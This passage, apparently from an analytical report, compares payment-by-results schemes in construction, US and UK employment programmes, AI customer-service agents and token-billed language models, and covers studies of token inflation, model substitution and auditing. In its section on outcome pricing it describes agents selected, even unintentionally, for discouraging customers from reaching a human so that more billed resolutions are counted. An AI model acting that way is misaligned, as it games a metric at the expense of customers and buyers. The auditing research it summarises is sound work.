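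This works as a cost-plus contract when costs overrun, so a supplier in the earlier example would still earn its fee of 8 if the work cost 130. BAA hoped that firms with a safe profit would report problems early and help each other fix them, instead of gathering evidence for an eventual dispute. The terminal opened on the planned date in March 2008 and cost about £4.3 billion, which was within budget according to the published accounts.

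At the opening, the baggage system backed up and British Airways cancelled hundreds of flights. Its chief executive, Willie Walsh, told MPs that late building work had cut into the time for testing, so calling the project "on time" is generous. Douglas had also run the project for BAA, so the best-known account of its success is not independent.

BAA had several advantages that a public buyer may lack. It bought construction work regularly and could offer good suppliers more of it. The terminal's planning inquiry lasted nearly four years, which left plenty of time for design. BAA's experienced managers could check the suppliers' accounts and work alongside their engineers. Even so, BAA went back to passing more of the risk to contractors on later Heathrow projects.

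HS2 Ltd also ended up holding nearly all the risk, and it had planned joint teams with its contractors. But it started building before the design was finished, and Stewart concluded that its "lean" client organisation was the wrong model for a project of that size.

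## Payment by results for employment programmes and customer-service agents

HS2 Ltd and BAA paid for construction work that they could inspect and measure as it progressed. A government that buys help for unemployed people finds that help harder to judge, so it often pays for a result instead, usually a job. Some companies that sell AI agents for customer service likewise charge only when the agent resolves a customer's problem. These newer contracts can be compared with the employment programmes, because governments have paid for employment results for decades and researchers have tested one of the programmes in a large randomised experiment.

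### How American training centres earned their bonuses

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) funded training for poor Americans until a new law replaced it in 1998. Martínez-Moyano and Marschke's *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems in JTPA* puts its budget at nearly $4 billion and the number of people it served at almost a million a year. More than 600 local centres offered classroom courses, subsidised work at private firms and help looking for a job.

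Each centre had a regular budget and could earn a bonus by meeting targets for trainees' pay and for the share in work when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. According to Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a successful centre could add as much as 20 to 30 per cent to its budget. Staff could not take the money home, but centres valued it because they could spend it more freely than their regular funds.

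This was a milder incentive than a true outcome-based contract, because most of a centre's money did not depend on results. Some centres used stronger incentives with their own subcontractors. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) describes a centre in Cook County, Illinois, that hired subcontractors on results-based terms and set them higher targets than it faced itself, so it could meet its own target even if a few subcontractors failed.

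Congress had asked for a measure of how much the programme increased people's earnings. That is the difference between what a person earns after the programme (Y₁) and what the same person would have earned without it (Y₀). Estimating Y₀ requires a comparison group and usually takes years. Centres needed quicker and cheaper feedback, so the targets used the trainees' results alone. The programme was meant to increase Y₁ − Y₀ over many years, but the bonus depended on Y₁ within about three months.

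### Three ways to earn the payment without the result

In an invented example, a government pays a supplier £1,000 for each client who finds a job, and proper help costs the supplier £300 per client.

| | Easy client | Hard client |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job without help | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a job with help | 65% | 25% |
| Supplier's expected profit if it helps | £350 | −£50 |
| Supplier's expected profit if it enrols the client and does nothing | £600 | £100 |
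| Government's cost per extra job, if the supplier helps | £13,000 | £1,667 |

The supplier can increase its income by choosing easy cases, which economists call cream-skimming. It can also claim results that would have happened anyway, as when it collects an expected £600 for an easy client it has not helped. And it can exploit the definition of the result. For example, if "finding a job" means being in work on the day the supplier closes the client's file, the supplier can close the file on a day when the client is in work.

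Once the supplier has taken on both clients, the payment gives it more reason to help the hard one, because helping raises its expected income by £150 for the hard client and £50 for the easy one. But neither amount covers the £300 cost. The government would have to pay at least £2,000 per job to make helping the hard client worthwhile, and at that price the supplier would expect £1,200 for each easy client it ignored.

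### Did the centres choose easy clients?

Providers under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) probably did, to some extent, favour people who were easier to place in jobs. About 71 per cent of the people who enrolled in JTPA in Tennessee in 1987 were placed. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, as summarised by Heckman and colleagues, estimated that the figure would have been about 62 per cent if eligible people had taken part at random.

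But that comparison also reflects choices that the centres did not make. Many eligible people had steady, badly paid jobs and did not want to be retrained, and others had never heard of the programme. Heckman and Smith therefore traced each step from eligibility to enrolment, using data from four centres and a national survey. Lack of awareness explained much of the low participation among people with less than ten years of schooling. Even so, among applicants whom a centre had accepted, those who were black, had not finished high school or had no recent work were less likely to end up enrolled. Staff have the most influence at this stage, although some applicants may have chosen to drop out.

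Heckman, Smith and Taber studied data on everyone who applied in Corpus Christi, Texas, and found the opposite bias, with caseworkers favouring applicants whose predicted earnings were low. The staff wanted to help the people who needed it most, and did so despite the bonus. This evidence comes from a single centre, but it shows that professional norms can outweigh a results payment, at least when the payment goes to the organisation's budget.

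The programme that replaced JTPA gave centres a stronger reason to be selective, because it dropped the statistical formula JTPA had provided for adjusting each centre's targets to its clients and local economy. A brief survey by the Department of Labor's Chicago office, which Barnow and Smith quote, then found local areas registering people at only half the JTPA rate. The disruption of starting a new programme may explain part of the fall, but some areas were also deciding whom to register by how likely they were to succeed. Helping people without registering them kept their failures out of the figures.

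### Whether the targets measured any benefit

Cream-skimming would matter little for efficiency if the people most likely to find work also gained most from training. Testing this requires an estimate of Y₀, which the National JTPA Study provided. At 16 centres, the study randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that had to wait 18 months. Surveys recorded their work and earnings after about 18 months and, for some, after about 30. The centres had volunteered, so they may not have been typical, but Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) report in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* that on average they resembled the other centres.

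An experiment can show the average effect on a group, but not what one person would have earned in the other group. Heckman and colleagues therefore compared people at the same rank, for example the median earner in each group. Among women, the programme made no difference to the lowest fifth, who earned nothing over the 18 months with or without it. From there up to the top tenth, the gain was fairly steady at around $800. The results for men were less regular, but again better earners showed no strong tendency to gain more.

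So a centre's choice among these people made little difference to total earnings, except for the bottom fifth of women, for whom training had no measurable effect in that time. Heckman and colleagues conclude that any objection to cream-skimming in JTPA has to rest on fairness. In the invented example above, by contrast, the hard client gained three times as much as the easy one. The JTPA finding depends on the assumption that training leaves people in the same order of earnings, which the experiment can't confirm.

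The second finding does more damage to the case for the targets, because groups that scored well on the official measures had not, on the whole, gained more from the programme. Heckman and colleagues divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre, and estimated each group's gain. In one regression, an extra dollar on the hourly wage at exit went with an extra gain of $465 over 18 months, but the standard error was $395, so the true figure could easily be zero. The wage explained about 3 per cent of the differences in gains between groups. Many of the other relationships were negative.

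One reason may be that good training encourages some people to study further, which lowers their earnings for a while. A centre that had this effect would score poorly on earnings measured three months later. The 13-week measures usually predicted the gains less well than those taken at exit.

Barnow and Smith collected seven studies of this question, covering various programmes, and only one clearly supported the usual measures. That study covered a scheme that trained welfare recipients for a single occupation, home health care. The clients were similar and got roughly the same training, so differences in their results were less likely to reflect differences in the people. In Job Corps, a residential programme for young people, the centres that the official rankings placed in the top third three years running did not produce systematically larger gains than those in the bottom third.

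Heckman and colleagues show why even a centre devoted to its trainees might pursue such targets. The bonus pays for next year's trainees, so the centre may serve this year's group worse to serve the next one better. If the targets are badly chosen and few centres win the bonus, what the losing centres sacrificed can outweigh the extra training the winners provide, and the programme achieves less than it would have without any bonus.

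### Closing the file on the right day

Many of JTPA's targets depended on whether a trainee had a job on the day the centre formally ended their participation. The centre could end it on the day the trainee finished a course if they had a job, or wait up to 90 days for them to find one if they didn't.

Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found both patterns in the records of the centres in the National JTPA Study. According to Barnow and Smith, exits of employed trainees were concentrated at the end of training, and exits of unemployed trainees at the end of the 90 days. The 90-day limit was a response to abuse under the programme before JTPA, where auditors had found people still enrolled two or three years after their last contact with it.

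Centres also timed when they closed files to suit the performance year, which ended on 30 June. In some states a centre gained nothing by beating its target. Suppose the target is 60 per cent and by June a centre has closed 200 files, 130 of them for people in work, giving it a score of 65 per cent. It can close another 16 files for people without jobs and still pass, because 130 is just over 60 per cent of 216. It then starts the new year with 16 fewer likely failures. A centre that was certain to miss the target could close all its unsuccessful files at once, since it had no bonus left to lose.

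*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) tested whether this manipulation of dates was harmless bookkeeping, and concluded that it harmed the programme's real purpose. The study compared trainees' gains at centres that seemed to manipulate dates more with gains at other centres, and the gains of people who left in June with those of people who left in other months. It also checked whether centres cut training short as the year ended. All of these comparisons suggested harm, which Barnow and Smith call surprisingly large. Outside the randomised comparison, however, differences between the trainees could account for some of the apparent harm.

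A centre could do something similar at the start by enrolling people only when they had a job lined up. It might informally help someone look for work, then enrol them, record the success and close the file in quick succession. At 12 of the study's centres, interviewers spoke to people whom the programme had accepted but never formally enrolled, and 53 per cent of them had received some service. In 1992 the Department of Labor ruled that centres must enrol people once they had assessed them.

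When the government began to measure employment 90 days after exit, case managers started keeping track of former trainees for 90 days. Some offered them childcare, transport and clothing allowances, or urged employers to keep them on until the third month. Administrators said they made no contact after that. Some of this help was probably useful, so the new definition did improve the service until the measurement date. Courty, in *Making Government Accountable*, describes the whole history as a loop in which the agency sets a measure, local managers learn to game it, and the agency revises it.

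### Britain's Work Programme

Britain tried a much purer form of payment by results. Its Work Programme, which took referrals from 2011 to 2017, used 18 main contractors and let them decide what help to give. The government tried to prevent cream-skimming by paying more for people it expected to be harder to place. These were the starting rates for two of the nine groups:

| | Jobseeker aged 18 to 24 | Former claimant of Incapacity Benefit |
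|---|---|---|
| Fee on joining | £400 | £600 |
| Fee for getting a job and staying in work | £1,200 after 26 weeks | £3,500 after 13 weeks |
| Further fees, one every four weeks | Up to 13 of £170 | Up to 26 of £370 |
| Most a contractor could earn | £3,810 | £13,720 |

The joining fee fell each year and then disappeared, after which contractors were paid only for results. Most of the money came from jobs that lasted, so a contractor could not earn much from a placement that ended after a week. This definition of a result was much harder to exploit than JTPA's exit date.

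Higher fees for harder-to-help participants did not stop contractors from neglecting them. The first report of the official evaluation, published by Becci Newton and colleagues in 2012 and based mainly on interviews with staff and participants, found that contractors concentrated on the people closest to work and gave others little attention, a practice known in the industry as "creaming and parking". The National Audit Office reported in 2014 that contractors planned to spend 54 per cent less on each participant in the harder-to-help groups than they had proposed in their bids. It also found that the programme, after a poor start, was performing about as well as earlier ones.

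The fees look generous. Spending £1,000 on a former Incapacity Benefit claimant would pay for itself if it raised the chance of earning the full £13,120 in results fees by 8 percentage points. For the young jobseeker, the increase would have to be 29 points. So contractors probably doubted that spending £1,000 would raise a former claimant's chances by even 8 points. The groups were also broad. A former claimant with a mild back problem brought the same fees as one with a severe mental illness, and a contractor could still choose which of them to work with.

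The department estimated how many jobs people would have found without the programme and set the contractors' minimum performance for the main groups 10 per cent above that level. But it did not deduct those jobs when it calculated payments. All 18 contractors missed the minimum in the first year and still collected a fee for each person who stayed in work long enough.

Koning and Heinrich (2013) note that performance-based contracts for getting people off welfare seem to raise measured results but often bring distortions, and that some governments have gone back to fixed payments.

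### What AI companies count as a resolution

A company that buys a customer-service agent wants its customers' problems solved. Many customers won't answer when asked whether that happened, so providers have to infer it from the conversation. Intercom was one of the first to charge for each problem solved, introducing its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents the following year at $2 per conversation, whether or not the customer's problem was solved.

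Definitions of a resolved case have since multiplied. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game*, an opinion piece, argues that buyers cannot compare prices because each company uses a different one. HubSpot charges if the customer has not asked for a human within 72 hours. Zendesk also waits for 72 hours of inactivity. In May 2026 it announced that a separate AI model of its own would check every resolution before billing, according to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*.

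| | When the buyer pays | If the customer gives up and says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom, at launch | The customer confirms, or leaves without asking for more help | Buyer pays |
| HubSpot | 72 hours pass without a request for a human | Buyer pays |
| Zendesk | 72 quiet hours pass and Zendesk's model accepts the resolution | Buyer pays if the model misses it |
| Salesforce, at launch | A conversation takes place | Buyer pays |

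TechTarget adds that Pegasystems charges once a case is closed and that ServiceNow combines usage and outcome charges. Salesforce now offers several pricing arrangements, including negotiated custom contracts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) says these contracts charge according to how much the AI increases revenue or reduces costs. Salesforce was also about to introduce outcome pricing for one of its agents, with more than one test of what counts as an outcome.

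OpenAI, which supplies models to many of these companies, now sells this way too. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that some major customers could pay only when OpenAI's AI completed tasks such as handling support requests. According to PYMNTS, the report relied on one unnamed source. A large buyer may be able to write its own definition of a completed task into such a deal, but a small firm that signs up on a website has to accept the provider's.

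### Which distortion each definition invites

The obvious weakness is treating silence as a resolution. A customer may stop replying because the answer worked, or because she gave up, phoned the company or decided to shop elsewhere. Suppose an agent that charges $1 per resolution handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 550 problems, 150 customers give up without saying so, and 300 ask for a human. If silence counts as success, the buyer pays $700, or about $1.27 per problem solved.

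The provider could then earn more by making it harder to reach a human. If 100 of the 300 customers who wanted one gave up instead, the bill would rise to $800 with no more problems solved. HubSpot's definition creates this incentive most directly, because a request for a human cancels the charge. The 72-hour wait gives customers time to come back, but it can't detect those who never do, much as measuring later failed to fix JTPA's targets.

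A check on each conversation reduces the temptation. Suppose Zendesk's model accepts every real resolution and rejects four out of five of the others. The bill in the example falls from $700 to $580, and frustrating another 100 customers would bring in $20 instead of $100. But Zendesk owns the model, and if the model became more lenient and rejected only two in five, the bill would rise to $640. This could happen without Zendesk planning it, because a company that adjusts its evaluator many times will more easily notice the adjustments that lose it money. The buyer sees only the verdicts.

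The evaluator also has limited evidence. If it reads only the conversation, it can check whether the agent promised a refund, but not whether the money arrived. A polite, confident and wrong answer can look like a resolution until the customer discovers the error, possibly after the 72 hours are over.

The provider has less room to choose easy cases than in JTPA, because the buyer normally decides which enquiries the agent receives, but it can still give up early on hard ones. If a difficult case would take many attempts and earn the same $1 as a password reset, the provider does better to pass it to the buyer's staff after the first try. In some cases the buyer would want this too, since a prompt transfer is better than a long and useless chat. Buyers can also be selective, and one that answers simple questions on a help page and sends the agent only hard ones will be expensive to serve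 at a standard price.

Under all these definitions, a vendor can charge for results that would have happened anyway. Some customers, for example, would have found the answer on the help page for free. The problem is greatest in contracts that pay for higher revenue, because sales rise and fall for many reasons. PYMNTS cites guidance from the payments company Stripe, which warns that an improvement "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality". Such contracts pay for Y₁, the sales with the agent, without anyone measuring Y₀, what sales would have been without it.

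The AI agent receives none of these fees, so it will discourage customers from reaching a human only if its instructions or training lead it to. A provider can cause this unintentionally if it compares several versions of its agent and keeps the one with the most billed resolutions, because that version may be the one that is good at ending conversations.

### What the buyer gains

Still, outcome pricing has the advantage that the provider pays for the agent's failures. Suppose each attempt costs the provider 30 cents in computing. Each success then costs 50 cents if the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and $1 if it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The buyer bears that difference when paying by usage, as with models billed by the token, but the provider bears it when the buyer pays a fixed price per resolution.

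The provider is also better placed to carry the risk. It knows more than the buyer about how well its agent works, and it can improve the agent or switch to a cheaper model. It serves many buyers, so a bad month at one of them matters less. The offer is also some evidence that the agent works, because a provider that knew its agent usually failed would be unwise to offer these terms. And the provider has a reason to prevent failures, as Gopal and Koka argued of fixed-price software suppliers.

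TechRadar is right that Zendesk's announcement means the company could be left with costs it can't pass on, but wrong to present this as a first for a company of its kind, because Intercom had been taking the same risk for about three years. Wanting proof that AI spending achieves something is understandable, since agents can "burn a lot of tokens" without making a meaningful difference, as an executive at Pegasystems told TechTarget.

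The employment evidence supports part of this case. Barnow and Smith cite research by Heinrich on an Illinois centre, where subcontractors whose contracts included performance incentives got much better results on wages and employment, up to a year after training ended. Suppliers respond to being paid for results. The National JTPA Study shows only that the result has to be well chosen. A good result may be easier to choose in customer service, because resetting a password is much the same job for every customer and the benefit is immediate. Customer service is closer to the home health care scheme, where the measures worked, than to JTPA as a whole.

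This transfers only limited risk to the provider, though. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a faulty washing machine, the provider loses at most a dollar in fees, while the company using the agent may lose the customer. Edinburgh's council had the same problem on a larger scale with its school walls.

### Measuring the difference directly

Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, thinks outcome-based pricing will be "problematic" until buyers get better at monitoring whether AI is working. Buyers can already do some monitoring, for example by contacting the customers from 200 randomly chosen conversations they paid for. If 20 customers still had their problem, the true share of all the conversations they paid for would probably be between 6 and 15 per cent, provided nearly everyone replied. Buyers could also count how many supposedly satisfied customers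 phone or write again within a fortnight, which would cost less and catch people who ignore surveys.

Neither check shows what the agent added. Barnow and Smith propose making random assignment a permanent part of employment programmes to measure this. A small share of clients would get only the basic service, and officials would judge the programme by how much better the other clients did. They admit that local centres might have too few clients for this to work, and it takes a long time to find out whether someone's career has improved.

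A busy support desk has neither problem. It could send a random one in twenty enquiries to its old help page or its human staff, then compare the two groups' repeat contacts, refunds and cancellations after a month. The buyer would then have its own estimate of Y₀, and could negotiate a price for the improvement instead of paying for every conversation in which the customer stopped replying.

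## Language models billed by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge a fixed price per token, a piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the customer pays for each token even if the answer fails.

Billing by the token closely resembles time and materials. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) treat the energy cost of an answer as proportional to its length, which fits their measurements. If a million tokens cost the provider £2 and the customer pays £2.50, β in the payment formula is 1.25, so the provider earns more by using more tokens. As with an hourly rate, it also earns more by producing each token more cheaply.

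The customer has less control than most people who pay by the hour. The provider writes the contract and counts the tokens, and according to *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) it can also set the default amount of reasoning. Many models generate long reasoning before they answer, which providers typically hide but still bill for. *CoIn* (2025) reports that this reasoning often makes up most of the cost. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a single test run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60 per cent of the bill, so overstating it by 30 per cent would have added about $12,000.

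### Taxi meters in Athens

A customer billed by the token depends on the seller's meter, as a taxi passenger in a strange city does. Economists call such services credence goods, because the seller knows better than the buyer how much the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't tell afterwards what she received. Car repairs and medical treatment are other examples.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues tested how drivers in Athens used this advantage. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, with three of them making each trip at almost the same time. One named the destination in Greek. Another did the same but added that he didn't know the city. The third said all this in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either. Hidden GPS devices recorded each route so that the researchers could work out the correct fare.

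Drivers who leased their taxis paid a fixed sum per shift, so they kept whatever they collected. In the working-paper version, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) estimated that a driver earned about 37 cents after fuel for each minute of detour, compared with 16 cents for each minute in a traffic jam.

Balafoutas (2013) reports in *Don't get taken for a ride* that drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours. Detours for the other two passengers were about twice as long on average. Roughly one in five of the English speakers paid more than the correct fare for the distance driven, compared with about 5 per cent of the Greek speakers. Most drivers were honest. The tariff was the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed fare would have prevented the cheating, but it does show that metered drivers padded the ride mainly when they thought the passenger wouldn't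 notice.

A second experiment tested whether it mattered who was paying. Four assistants took 400 taxi rides in Athens, always telling the driver that they didn't know the city. Every passenger asked for a receipt, and half added that they needed it to claim the fare back from their employer (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, 2013). According to LSE Business Review's *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (2017), that remark raised the rate of overcharging from 20 to 37 per cent and the average price by 6.7 per cent, but did not lead to longer detours.

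The researchers suggest that a passenger on expenses doesn't mind a bigger bill but still minds wasting time. A false surcharge also uses no fuel. The researchers could not rule out that drivers felt better about cheating a company than a person, though that would not explain why only the charges changed.

When employees use AI agents billed by the token, their company pays the bill. An employee may complain if an agent takes too long, but has little reason to check how many tokens it used.

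Token billing gives a provider three ways to overcharge. It can report tokens that the model never generated, generate tokens the job doesn't need, or answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises and bills for.

### One text, several token counts

Even when the customer can read every word of an answer, the provider can misreport the number of tokens, because the same text can be split in several ways. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model wrote four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

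Competition can make over-reporting tokens more tempting. A provider that charges 20 per cent less per token than its rival but reports 25 per cent more tokens earns the same for each answer, and its lower advertised price attracts more customers.

One possible safeguard is to make the provider disclose how likely the model was to choose each reported token. Many services stop their models from choosing very unlikely tokens, so a customer could challenge a split of the text that the model would never have produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. With a small Llama model set to write more randomly than usual, a simple program could overcharge by up to 11.2 per cent under the loosest reported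 limit on unlikely tokens, and by up to 1.8 and 0.28 per cent under progressively tighter limits.

Their preferred remedy is to charge by the character. Suppose the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens. If two splits of the same text had different prices, the provider could gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, every split must cost the same, including the one that puts each character in a separate token. The price of a text must therefore be the sum of the prices of its characters:

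price = Σ (number of times character σ appears × price of σ).

If every character costs the same, the bill is the length of the text multiplied by a fixed rate, and the customer can check it. A provider that charges £10 per million tokens, with an average of a quarter of a token per character, would instead charge £2.50 per million characters.

The provider's average profit would stay about the same, but it would earn less on text with few characters per token, which is common in languages other than English. In a test that assumed a 20 per cent margin under token billing, the provider would still have profited on 92.4 per cent of the same Llama model's answers.

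Payment per character doesn't discourage wordiness, because the provider still earns more for a longer answer. Customers also can't check the length of hidden reasoning, because they can't see the characters they're billed for.

### Auditing the count

Another approach keeps token billing and checks the reported numbers. In October 2025, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proposed a sequential audit in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*. A sequential audit updates its evidence after every answer and can stop as soon as there is enough.

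The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, she uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use, on average, to write exactly that text. She subtracts this estimate from the number the provider reported and calls the difference E. For an honest provider, E varies from answer to answer but averages zero.

She also keeps a score, M, which starts at 1. After each answer she multiplies it by

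1 + λE,

where λ is a small positive number that determines how much weight each answer gets. If M passes 20, she flags the provider.

M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that the provider is cheating. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at £1. The chance that M ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the audit lasts, as long as λ is small enough to keep M from going negative. If the provider is dishonest, the gambler tends to win. With λ at 0.07, the value used for the Llama model, a provider that always added exactly two tokens would increase M by 14 per cent per answer, and the auditor would flag it after 23 answers. If the provider always added one token, the auditor would need 45 answers. Real values of E vary from answer to answer, so an audit can take longer.

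In the experiments, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It ran 150 times on each of three honest providers and flagged none of them. All the providers were simulations using fairly small open models. To audit a real company's private model, the auditor would need access to the model's probabilities, which the company might grant only if the law required it. The audit also can't detect unnecessary text, because it only compares the token count with the text.

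Other researchers have tried to check reasoning that the customer can't see. *CoIn* lets a trusted third party check fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and detected inflated counts with up to 94.7 per cent success. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* estimates the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that current audits can miss large amounts of inflation, and recommends relying on evidence outside the provider's control, such as a third party's rerun of the job.

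These studies show that providers have an incentive and an opportunity to inflate their token counts, but not that any named provider has done so. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote the cheating programs in their experiments themselves. They accept that misreporting would break a provider's terms of service and risk its reputation, but doubt that this is enough protection, since companies in other industries have cheated when the incentive was strong. The market also includes many small providers with less reputation to lose.

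### Paying for needless reasoning

A provider can report usage accurately and still increase the bill by having the model do more work than the job needs. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes overstating the token count from adding low-effort or irrelevant text to the reasoning. Even without this padding, reasoning can be excessive if it costs more than the improvement in the answer is worth.

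Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, give an example in which a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents and the provider charges 25 per cent more than its costs:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Value to the customer, less the price | $1.09 | $0.55 |
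| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

The provider makes 19 cents more with long reasoning, but the customer is 54 cents worse off. She stays because the only rival's best offer would leave her with just 38 cents of value. So competition limits the waste only when another provider offers something nearly as good.

In their general model, a provider's profit is its market share multiplied by its margin per query. Each provider chooses the amount of reasoning that maximises its profit, given what the others do. In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and general questions, the resulting inefficiency was up to 19 per cent. The researchers suggest replacing this market with an auction in which providers bid on quality as well as price.

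Needless reasoning is harder to prove than a false token count, because the amount of reasoning worth buying varies by customer. If the customer in the example valued each percentage point at 5 cents, she would do slightly better with long reasoning. The provider may not know which kind of customer it has, and can always say it was being careful.

A model may also reason for too long because its training accidentally rewarded longer answers, even if the provider never meant to inflate the bill.

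### Serving a cheaper model

A customer who pays for an advanced language model may get a cheaper one, much as a client billed for an expert may get a trainee. There is some evidence of this from real services.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known companies' models. It asked each service a set of questions and compared the answers with the typical responses of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Of 24 connections tested, 11 failed the check and another three differed substantially from the official model. At two services, requests for GPT-5 got answers that looked more like those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. At two, requests for a DeepSeek reasoning model got answers resembling those of the non-reasoning version.

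This is evidence of substitution by some unofficial sellers, but it provides little information about the companies that developed the models. Fingerprints also can't show whether a reseller intended the substitution, because its own supplier may have misled it.

Substitution is harder to detect when a provider swaps the model for only a few requests. Honest providers also use different settings and hidden instructions, which change the style of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this by adjusting for differences that affect all the answers, then counting the answers that still look unusual for the advertised model. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 7 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent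 of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it almost never detected the change. The auditor also has to run the advertised model herself, which rules out models that their developers keep private.

### Flat subscriptions

Many people pay a flat monthly fee for a language model instead. β is then zero, as under a fixed-price building contract, and every token reduces the provider's profit. Suppose again that a million tokens cost the provider £2 and sell for £2.50 when billed individually, and that a cheaper model could produce them for 50p. The provider's profit would change as follows:

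| For a million tokens | Billed by the token | Flat subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Report them without generating them | +£2.50 | £0 |
| Generate them needlessly | +£0.50 | −£2.00 |
| Leave them out when they would have helped | −£0.50 | +£2.00 |
| Generate them with the cheaper model | +£1.50 | +£1.50 |

A subscriber therefore has less reason to worry about padded answers and more reason to worry about ones that are too short or hasty. The provider has the same incentive to substitute a cheaper model whether it charges by subscription or by the token. Overcounting tokens could matter again if the subscription has a usage limit, because the customer would reach the limit sooner and might pay for a more expensive plan.

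The provider can't keep reducing the work it does, because subscribers may cancel. When a customer notices a mistake, the provider also has to try again at its own expense, as the Indian software firm does with rework under a fixed price.

Providers can already vary the amount of reasoning between requests, and Artola Velasco and colleagues mention that GPT-5 does this automatically. Customers benefit when an easy question gets a quick answer, but the same control would let a provider save money by using less reasoning on subscribers' hard questions. One way to test this prediction from the arithmetic would be to put the same hard questions to a company's subscription and token-billed services and compare the answers. A difference would not confirm the prediction, because the company might have chosen different settings for other reasons, such as speed.

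## Performance-based contracts designed for language models

Token billing rewards a provider for generating more text, and a flat subscription rewards it for generating less. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed contracts that pay for the measured quality of an answer, regardless of which model produced it or how long it reasoned. They also calculate how large the payment must be for a good model to earn the provider more than a cheap one. Companies that charge per resolution use a similar approach to payment.

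### Choosing which scores to pay for

Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen began this line of work with *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024). In their setting, the buyer can score an answer but can't see which model wrote it. The score is evidence about the model, so deciding which scores to pay for is much like designing a statistical test.

Suppose a provider can use a cheap model at 2p an answer or a capable one at 10p. An evaluator rates 50 per cent of the cheap model's answers poor, 40 per cent fair and 10 per cent good. For the capable model, the figures are 20, 50 and 30 per cent. The buyer pays B pence for an answer that passes and nothing for one that fails. If a is the capable model's chance of passing and b the cheap model's, the provider does at least as well with the capable model when

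B(a − b) ≥ 8.

| Ratings that pass | a | b | Smallest sufficient B | Average payment per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or good | 80% | 50% | 27p | 21p |
| Good only | 30% | 10% | 40p | 12p |

The stricter rule costs less on average because a good rating is much stronger evidence that the provider used the capable model, but it leaves an honest provider unpaid for seven answers in ten. The laxer rule has the lower maximum payment. It pays for every rating that the capable model is more likely to earn than the cheap one, and a simple test of which model wrote the answer would use the same criterion.

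Buyers rarely know a provider's costs, so Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen looked for contracts that work across a range of possible costs. They proved that the best of these contracts correspond to the best statistical tests. In their experiments with model benchmarks, the buyer lost little by not knowing the exact costs.

The payment has to be large when two models' scores are hard to tell apart. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) gives an example from a public leaderboard of software tasks, where Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 per cent at less than a third of the cost. By the formula above, a buyer who paid for each solved task separately would have to pay, on average, nearly four times what Opus costs to run. Judging many tasks together would make the models easier to tell apart and lower the payment.

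### Paying a share of the value

A provider also decides how long a model reasons. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model both choices. They measure quality q as the percentage of questions answered correctly, and assume that it depends on the number of tokens x:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly extra tokens bring it there. Each token helps less than the one before. The buyer gives the provider a share α of the value of the answers. If a token costs c, in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the buyer, the provider's profit is αq − cx. It adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns, so

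x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk).

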